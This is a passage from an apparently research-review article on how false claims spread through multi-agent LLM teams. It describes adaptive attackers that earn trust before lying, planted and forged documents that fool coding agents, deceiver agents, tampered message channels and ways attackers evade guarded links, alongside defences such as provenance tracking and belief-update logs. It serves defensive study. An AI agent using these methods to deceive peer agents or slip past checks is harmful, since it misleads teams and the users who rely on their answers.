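Abedini and colleagues propose that agents give less attention to unreliable neighbours. The system's owner first asks every agent ten warm-up questions with known answers. An agent's trust score is the square of its accuracy, so 80 per cent correct gives a score of 0.64. The software prints the score beside each of that agent's messages, and the other agents have instructions to follow trusted neighbours over a simple majority.

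The table gives the ASR in per cent, averaged over the topologies. An adaptive attacker answers the warm-up questions correctly before arguing for wrong answers. In the last row, the owner also updates the scores on a random fifth of the later questions.

| Attacker and defence | Ministral 3 14B | Qwen3 235B | GPT-5 mini | GPT-OSS-120B | MiniMax M2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attacker, no trust scores | 49 | 22 | 19 | 9 | 10 |
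| Ordinary attacker, warm-up scores | 21 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| Adaptive attacker, warm-up scores | 78 | 61 | 83 | 95 | 46 |
| Adaptive attacker, updated scores | 36 | 8 | 35 | 15 | 17 |

The scores worked well against an attacker that always argued for wrong answers. But when an attacker earned trust first, fixed scores were far worse than no scores, because the other agents then followed the attacker.

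An honest agent that reads a planted document can resemble this adaptive attacker, because it answers ordinary questions well and gets only the target question wrong. If it is the only member with web access, it may earn the highest score in the warm-up, and the others would then give its report about Tim Cook more weight. Later updates would catch the error only if the owner happened to test that question and already knew the answer.

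### Claims that no agent can check

Agents that know nothing about a subject cannot check a claim against their training. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this situation with 540 claims about invented things. This is not the group behind *NetSafe*. One of six agents had instructions to promote the claim, and the other five decided for themselves whether to accept it.

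The agents exchanged messages, kept private memories and searched a shared simulated web. The promoter published a supporting article before the honest agents' first turn, and any honest agent that accepted the claim published another. None of the genuine background pages mentioned the invented subject, so nothing contradicted the claim directly.

When asked about a claim with no other information, the ten models accepted at most 9 per cent of claims. After ten rounds in the network, honest agents accepted an average of 35 per cent when running on Claude Sonnet 5, 40 per cent on Claude Opus 5, 50 per cent on GPT-5.5, 88 per cent on Gemini 2.5 Flash and 94 per cent on Qwen3-32B. Larger models were not consistently safer. Less plausible claims spread somewhat less, but the four Qwen models still accepted 82 per cent of claims the researchers classed as impossible.

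The shared web probably contributed more to these rates than persuasion between agents did. Every honest agent searched for the exact wording of the claim and read the top three results, so it could find the promoter's article without hearing about it from a neighbour. For most models, changing who could message whom barely altered the final acceptance rate. Acceptance also stayed high when honest agents published nothing.

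The same explanation fits the results on persistence. In tests with two small models, Yu and colleagues silenced the promoter after the fifth round but left its articles online and the other agents' memories intact. Five rounds later, acceptance had changed by less than one percentage point. Leaving the promoter active would have added at most 2.6 points. Silencing the promoter did not undo the damage, but the agents could still find the evidence that had convinced them. A test that deleted the articles and kept the memories would show whether the belief could survive without that evidence.

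Here, a reminder to think independently and judge the evidence reduced acceptance only from 84 to 80 per cent, and labelling the genuine pages as official reduced it only to 83. Becker and colleagues' warning probably worked better because their agents often knew enough to reject the false passage, whereas an agent has no such knowledge about an invented product.

Specific corrections helped more. Articles refuting the claim, added after the promoter had left, reduced acceptance to 57 per cent, and a correction sent to every honest agent reduced it to 28 per cent. Both methods require someone to discover that the claim is false.

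### One agent for each document

The strongest argument for discussion comes from systems whose agents read different documents. MADAM-RAG (2025), one of the consistency checks in the PURPOSE tests, gives each retrieved document to its own agent, which answers from that document alone. Another model call, the aggregator, combines the answers and explains its choice. The agents then read the combined answer and explanation, and defend or revise their own answers in further rounds.

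In reported results, MADAM-RAG outperformed other RAG systems by up to 15.8 percentage points on FaithEval, which tests whether a system rejects false information. It gained up to 11.4 points on AmbigDocs, where documents give different answers because they concern different people or things with the same name. An ordinary vote is poorly suited to such questions because it returns one winner even if several answers are valid. An aggregator can report them all and explain which person or thing each answer concerns.

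These gains combine the effects of separate reading, the aggregator and the later rounds, so they do not contradict the finding that discussion adds nothing to a vote when one agent in three is misinformed. The developers also built a harder test, RAMDocs, which mixes ambiguous questions with false and irrelevant documents. They found much room for improvement, especially when the evidence for the right answer and the misinformation were out of balance.

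Becker and colleagues have more direct evidence that discussion can spread the truth. They also gave true passages to one or all three agents. On WinoGrande, a single informed agent produced 48 to 81 per cent of the improvement that three did, while a single misinformed agent produced only 25 to 28 per cent of the damage that three did. The difference was smaller on CWQ and disappeared there for GLM. Uninformed agents can often recognise a good answer once they see it, but in a vote the one agent that had it would usually lose.

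Discussion is therefore most useful when the right answer depends on evidence that only a minority of agents have but the others can judge. A vote without discussion is safer when most agents would have been right on their own, because discussion gives the misinformed minority a chance to persuade the majority to change its answers. Voting is safer only if the agents in that majority have also read different sources. In a team that shares a poisoned knowledge base, most members may be misinformed. Discussion then tends to do better than a vote but still produces many wrong answers.

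MADAM-RAG has the same weakness when planted texts dominate the retrieved documents. If all five retrieved documents come from PoisonedRAG, each of the five agents defends a planted document and no genuine one enters the discussion. Even a single planted text can succeed if it explains away its conflict with the other documents, as PURPOSE's texts often did when MADAM-RAG ran on DeepSeek-V3.2.

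## Chains of agents in which later members never see the source

In a debate, every agent has some way to check what the others say. Even the agents that Becker and colleagues left without a passage could compare another agent's answer with their own. Many working teams instead pass work along a chain, in which one agent searches, another summarises the results, and a third writes the answer from the summary without opening a document.

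Suppose the searching agent finds the planted report and passes on the claim that Tim Cook runs OpenAI. The writing agent may dispute the claim, because its training data named Sam Altman. But if the user asks how long a small company accepts returns, the writing agent has only the number in the summary, and no agent on the team disputes it. Detectors such as BlindGuard, which look for disagreement within the team, would have little disagreement to detect.

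*From Spark to Fire* (2026) distinguishes factuality errors, which bring false content into a team, from faithfulness errors, in which an agent misreports the material it relies on. Seeing the source is more useful for catching faithfulness errors. If the searching agent misreports a genuine returns policy, the writing agent can find the mistake by reading the policy. If the searching agent accurately repeats a planted policy, its message matches the document, so reading the document exposes the falsehood only if something in it looks suspicious.

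### Five aggregators behind a corrupted worker

*Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent* (Wang and Mannby, 2026) describes a November 2026 experiment on a chain of three agents. The questions were about short invented stories, so no model could know the answers from training. Each question had two possible answers, both of which appeared in the story. In one story, Kessa Lorn designs a compact and Kessa Cole surveys a nearby road, and the question is who designed the compact.

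An attacking agent argued to a worker agent that the wrong answer was correct. The worker reported its conclusion to an aggregator, which gave the final answer without seeing the story or the attacker's argument. The table gives the percentage of wrong final answers for each of five aggregators from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

| Aggregator | Runs | Honest worker | Corrupted worker | Corrupted worker, aggregator sees the source |
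|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 150 | 0 | 98.0 | 0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 180 | 0 | 97.2 | 0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 150 | 0 | 96.0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 150 | 0 | 95.3 | 0 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 150 | 0 | 94.7 | 0 |

No aggregator made an error in the 780 runs with an honest worker. The attacker misled the worker in 757 of the 780 runs with an attack, and the aggregator repeated the error in 751 of those.

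These rates mostly reflect how often the attacker fooled the worker, rather than how good the aggregators' judgement was. An aggregator that has only a report naming Kessa Cole has no reason to answer "Kessa Lorn", and a careful person would make the same mistake.

Giving the aggregator the source removed every error, although the attacker misled the workers as often as before. But the false claim came from an attacking agent, and the source was a genuine story that contradicted it. In a poisoned knowledge base, the source might be the planted text.

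Wang and Mannby also tested agents that had read the story and then lost access to it. Thirteen models first answered from the story, and a supposed expert then contradicted them. When the models could no longer see the story, GPT-5.5 changed a right answer to a wrong one on 20 of 180 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 168 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on all 180. When they could still see it, 12 of the 13 models never changed a right answer, even when the expert cited support. The exception, GPT-3.5, did so on 90 questions.

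### A strong model that relies on a weaker reader

Another of Wang and Mannby's experiments is closer to knowledge poisoning because the falsehood came from a planted document. They put forged records into a store of files, left the genuine record in place, and tested two coding products, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. A careful reader could notice that each forgery was older than the record it claimed to correct and lacked a catalogue line that every genuine record had.

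The product's main model either searched the files itself or had a cheaper model search them and read only that model's report. The table shows how many of 180 questions the system answered correctly without the forgery but answered with the forged claim when the forgery was present. A dash means the test was not run.

| Product and forgery | Main model reads | Cheaper model reads, alone | Main model answers from the cheaper model's report |
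|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, archivist's note | 1 | 22 | 20 |
| Claude Code, five forged documents | 1 | 136 | 75 |
| Claude Code, correction notice | 31 | – | 128 |
| Codex, archivist's note | 0 | 58 | 44 |
| Codex, five forged documents | 99 | – | 122 |
| Codex, correction notice | 172 | – | 180 |

Delegating the reading did great harm only when the main model would otherwise have caught the forgery. Wang and Mannby stress that the main models made only two errors in 1,080 runs when they read the files themselves, but that total leaves out the forgeries in the table that fooled them more often. A well-made forgery can fool the main models even without delegation. When the two signs were removed from the correction notice, they accepted it on 175 questions in Claude Code and on all 180 in Codex.

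Delegation itself did not cause the errors. When the main model sent a copy of itself to read the archivist's note, it made no errors in Claude Code and one in Codex. The cheaper model often left the warning signs out of its reports. In the Claude Code test with five forged documents, the main model detected the missing catalogue line every time it opened the forgery, but the cheaper model's report mentioned the problem in only 96 of 180 runs. The main model then gave the forged answer in 21 of those 96 runs and in 54 of the 84 runs where the report left the problem out. But with the archivist's note, leaving out the warning made no clear difference.

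Models accepted the same false report 85 per cent of the time when it was labelled as the result of a delegated search and 46 per cent of the time when it was labelled as a message from a colleague.

Wang and Mannby then tried two kinds of verifier on 40 questions. Without a verifier, the system got 15 wrong. It got three wrong with a verifier that required the cheaper model to quote the original record, and one wrong with a verifier told only that the store might be unreliable. The difference between three and one could easily be chance ($p=0.63$), but both verifiers did clearly better than none.

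They conclude that suspicion alone is enough. Forty questions are too few to show that the two verifiers work equally well, and the forgeries contained signs that a suspicious reader could find. The test also counted only errors caused by forgeries, so it does not show how often a sceptical verifier would reject a genuine correction. Telling the main model to read the record itself left no errors in 40 runs, but this loses much of the saving from using a cheaper reader.

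### When each agent holds part of the evidence

Agents may also be unable to check a claim because each has seen something different. In *When Truth Is Distributed* (August 2026), Yan, Yue and colleagues studied this with 120 stories in which characters move an object from place to place. Each of five agents knew only the moves its character had seen. No agent could work out alone where the object ended up, but the group could by combining what they knew.

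Two agents had seen the last move. All agents were honest in one condition, and in the other, one of the two witnesses lied, for example by inventing a later move that returned the object to its previous place. The agents shared their testimonies, held three rounds of discussion and voted privately after each round. The three teams ran on GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.5.

The results count only the four agents other than the possible deceiver. When all five agents were honest, a majority of these four found the right place in 72.5 per cent of 360 runs. With a deceiver, this fell to 14.2 per cent. In about half of the remaining runs, the majority chose the false place, and in the rest the group reached no answer.

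The fall to 14.2 per cent overstates the agents' failure, because "unknown" was a reasonable answer. Yan and colleagues built the stories so that the testimonies fitted two accounts, one in which the deceiver was lying and one in which the honest witness was. The agents knew that at most one of them might be unreliable, but they could not tell which one from the testimonies. The majority accepted the false account in roughly 43 per cent of runs, and these are the clearest failures.

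To trace how the claims spread, Yan and colleagues gave each piece of testimony an identifier. An agent that stated a fact in the discussion had to cite the testimony or earlier message it relied on. Following these citations back leads to the original testimony, which they call the claim's evidence root. The number of steps is its propagation order:

1. The deceiver testifies that the object went back to the green bottle.
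2. Amelia cites this testimony in the first round, which is order 1.
3. Lucas cites Amelia's message in the second round, which is order 2.
4. Mason cites Lucas's message in the third round, which is order 3.

By the third round, claims held by agents that relied only on the false testimony had an average order of 2.66, close to the maximum of 3, compared with 1.33 for agents that relied only on the honest witness. Of the agents that held only the true testimony after the first round, 83 per cent had also picked up the false one by the second, while 38 per cent of those that held only the false testimony had picked up the true one. Fewer than 45 per cent of the agents that held both voted for the right place. However, citations record what an agent says it relied on, and something else may have changed its vote.

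In a further test on GPT-5.5, the deceiver left before the discussion began. A majority of the other agents found the right place in 93 of 120 runs when the departing agent had given no testimony, but in only 37 when it had given false testimony. In the last round, 273 honest agents still cited the false testimony, and 197 of them supported it. The testimony misled agents even though the deceiver was not there to argue for it. However, it stayed on a public board where agents could reread it, so the test does not show that the claim would have survived through their repetitions alone.

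Yan and colleagues also added three observers who had no evidence of their own and spoke after each round. The observers cut the number of majorities for the false place by 90 per cent, but also reduced the number for the right one. This trade-off is good for a team that can wait for more evidence, but not for one that must decide.

### Shared and divided information

*MESA* (Li, Domico and colleagues, 2026) compared teams whose members share information with teams whose members divide it. In their customer-service team, one agent sees the customer's records, another sees the company's policy, and a supervisor decides whether to approve a refund, exchange or repair. The researchers rewrote the messages on one channel at a time, so the false claims came from tampered messages rather than poisoned documents. They defined the attack success rate (ASR) as the share of tasks that the team got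 right without the attack but wrong with it.

In customer service, the average attack success rate (ASR) ranged from about 35 per cent in a chain to 10 per cent in a mesh. In a debate over mathematics and commonsense questions, it was at most about 7 per cent. Every debating agent had the question and could work out an answer, whereas the customer service supervisor depended on facts that only one other agent had seen. Giving all agents the same information helps against tampered messages, but not if that information is itself poisoned.

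The figures for chains and meshes measure the risk from one compromised channel, not one compromised agent. A chain of five agents has four channels, and a fact from the first agent must cross all of them to reach the last. A mesh of five has twenty channels, so other messages may make up for one that the attacker rewrites. But a compromised agent in a mesh could send the same falsehood on all four of its outgoing channels. This may partly explain why the chain did worst here but best in *NetSafe*, where the attacker was at one end and every agent could answer from its own knowledge.

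The results of *NetSafe* and of Abedini and colleagues suggest that the star is risky mainly when the false claim reaches the centre. When Li, Domico and colleagues attacked only channels that an outsider could plausibly reach, attacks succeeded 16.3 per cent of the time in the star, compared with 4 or 5 per cent in the chain, ring and mesh. Liang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested relayed instructions instead of false facts in *Don't Trust Your Upstream*, and found that stars and trees were generally easier to attack than chains and meshes.

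### Passing the source with the claim

One remedy is to send the source along with each claim. Cao and Dou (2026), in *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, tested this in November 2026, without an attacker, on claims that Wikipedia evidence neither supported nor contradicted. Each claim passed through five agents, each of which summarised it for the next. In the version that tracked provenance, agents also received and returned a record of the claim's source, evidence, support status and history.

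When all five agents ran on the same model, 63 per cent of claims kept their meaning to the end without the record, compared with 97 per cent with it. Without the record, 31 per cent of the factual statements in the last agent's output had no support in the original claim or the evidence, compared with 2 per cent with it. Only 31 per cent of claims kept their meaning when they passed through five different models without the record.

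The format may explain part of the improvement. Agents without the provenance record wrote a free summary, while those with it filled in a form that had a separate field for the claim, so they could copy the claim. Cao and Dou did not test the same form without the provenance information.

Their method also doesn't check or block claims. It preserves the claim with a note that the claim lacks support, and someone still has to act on the note. If the claim came from a planted document, the method would pass the false claim along more accurately, but it would also give an investigator a document to inspect and delete.

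Agents kept the whole record in 84 to 94 per cent of cases at each stage. If failures at different stages were independent, about 60 per cent of records would pass all five checks. Software that attached the record automatically would avoid this loss and be harder to mislead. *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that naming a source changes how much weight a model gives a claim, even when nothing confirms that the source is real. A planted text could exploit this by including an invented source for the agent to copy into its record.

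Few existing systems could support such checks across a whole team. The survey *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that systems often record sources or tool calls but rarely connect these records across agents. *Grading the Narrators* (2026) proposes judging each claim partly by the agents that passed it on, an idea taken from the Islamic practice of grading the people who transmitted a report. The main model could use these grades to identify a weak reader, but a reliable agent can still pass on a planted document.

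### Counting sources instead of messages

*Evidence Integration in Large Language Models* warns that agents with the same documents, search tool or family of models may provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. When errors follow a normal distribution and have equal variance, $k$ sources whose errors have correlation $\rho$ are worth

$$\frac{k}{1+(k-1)\rho}$$

independent sources. Five agents repeating one page ($\rho=1$) are therefore worth one source. With a correlation of 0.5, five agents are worth about 1.7.

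A simple remedy is to tell the model to count each source once. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) tested this instruction in November 2026. Four models estimated the probability of a yes-or-no fact from six reports, three from each of two sources. Each report was right 65 per cent of the time. The prompt stated how reliable the reports were and how closely reports from the same source were related, so the researchers could calculate the correct probability.

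The instruction improved Claude Haiku 5.5's estimates when reports from the same source were exact copies. When the reports erred independently, it made the estimates worse, because the model was told to ignore later reports that contained real evidence. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol followed the instruction in all 744 of these cases, and their estimates went from almost exact to typically off by about 21 percentage points. GPT-6 Luna followed it in only 165 cases, but its estimates improved slightly because they had been worse to begin with.

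Counting each source once therefore works for copies of the same report, but it can discard evidence when several agents observe one source separately. The team must also know which messages share a source. The models in this test received that information, and nobody tried to deceive them. An attacker who plants five differently worded documents, as in PoisonedRAG, could make one falsehood look as if it came from five sources.

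### Guarding the most important links

Checking every message takes time and blocks some true ones. Li, Domico and colleagues therefore rank channels by how much damage a false message could do and check only the highest-ranked. They found that the most dangerous fifth of the channels accounted for 59 per cent of successful attacks in customer service.

The ranking does not require examples of attacks. It averages eight measures for each channel $e$:

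$$\mathrm{MESA}(e)=\frac{1}{8}\sum_{f=1}^{8}\tilde r_f(e)$$

where $\tilde r_f(e)$ is the channel's rank on measure $f$, scaled so that a higher value means more risk. Six measures describe the channel's position, such as how many of the shortest routes between agents pass through it. For the other two, the operator runs ordinary tasks after removing the channel or replacing its messages with empty filler, and records how many more tasks the team gets wrong.

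The researchers paired this ranking with a detector that checks whether the receiver's other evidence supports a message's claims. The detector replaces a suspicious message with a neutral one.

| Channels checked | Attacks prevented (%) | Correct answers without an attack (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One fifth, chosen at random | 14.0 | 97.4 |
| One fifth, chosen by the ranking | 32.2 | 93.3 |
| All | 34.0 | 90.9 |

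The detector prevented almost as many attacks by checking the top fifth of channels as by checking all of them, but even with every channel checked, two thirds of attacks succeeded. It would be most useful when a receiver relies on one other agent for a fact, but it probably works worst there because the receiver has no other evidence to compare the fact with.

An attacker can also avoid the guarded channels. In tests on chains, rings and stars, the defender guarded two channels and the attacker tampered with three. The attack success rate was 9 per cent when the attacker knew only the ranking of the channels, but 58 per cent when the attacker knew which ones the defender had chosen. When the defender instead picked two of the top four at random before each run, the 58 per cent rate fell to 48 per cent, but the 9 per cent rate rose to 13 per cent.

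### Logging why an agent changed its answer

A more ambitious proposal from October 2026 would record every change in what an agent accepts as true. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems*, represent each accepted claim as

$$b=(v,u,e,s,r)$$

where $v$ is how strongly the agent holds the claim, $u$ its uncertainty, $e$ the evidence, $s$ the reliability of the source, and $r$ how open the claim is to manipulation. Before an agent changes its position, software compares the size of the change with the evidence for it. A large change with little evidence does not go through.

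Agreement among agents would count for less if they shared sources, offered little evidence or seemed to be coordinating. The log would also record which message changed each agent's answer.

Li, Wang and colleagues ran simulations in which their method reduced manipulation, but they chose the rules by which the simulated agents updated their beliefs. Their small prototype cut unsafe responses from 68 to 8 per cent on 1,013 cases of deception involving text and images, and wrongly blocked 1 per cent of harmless cases. In 400 tests of attacks on agents' tools and memories, it cut harmful tool choices from 6.5 per cent to zero without blocking any safe tools.

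Neither prototype test measured whether a false fact spread from one agent to another, so the rule for discounting agreement has not been tested against such spread. Li, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the extra layer adds complexity, may accumulate its own errors and could block legitimate changes. They also warn that a record of which beliefs are easiest to change could help someone manipulate users. A planted document could still get through because it looks like evidence to the agent.
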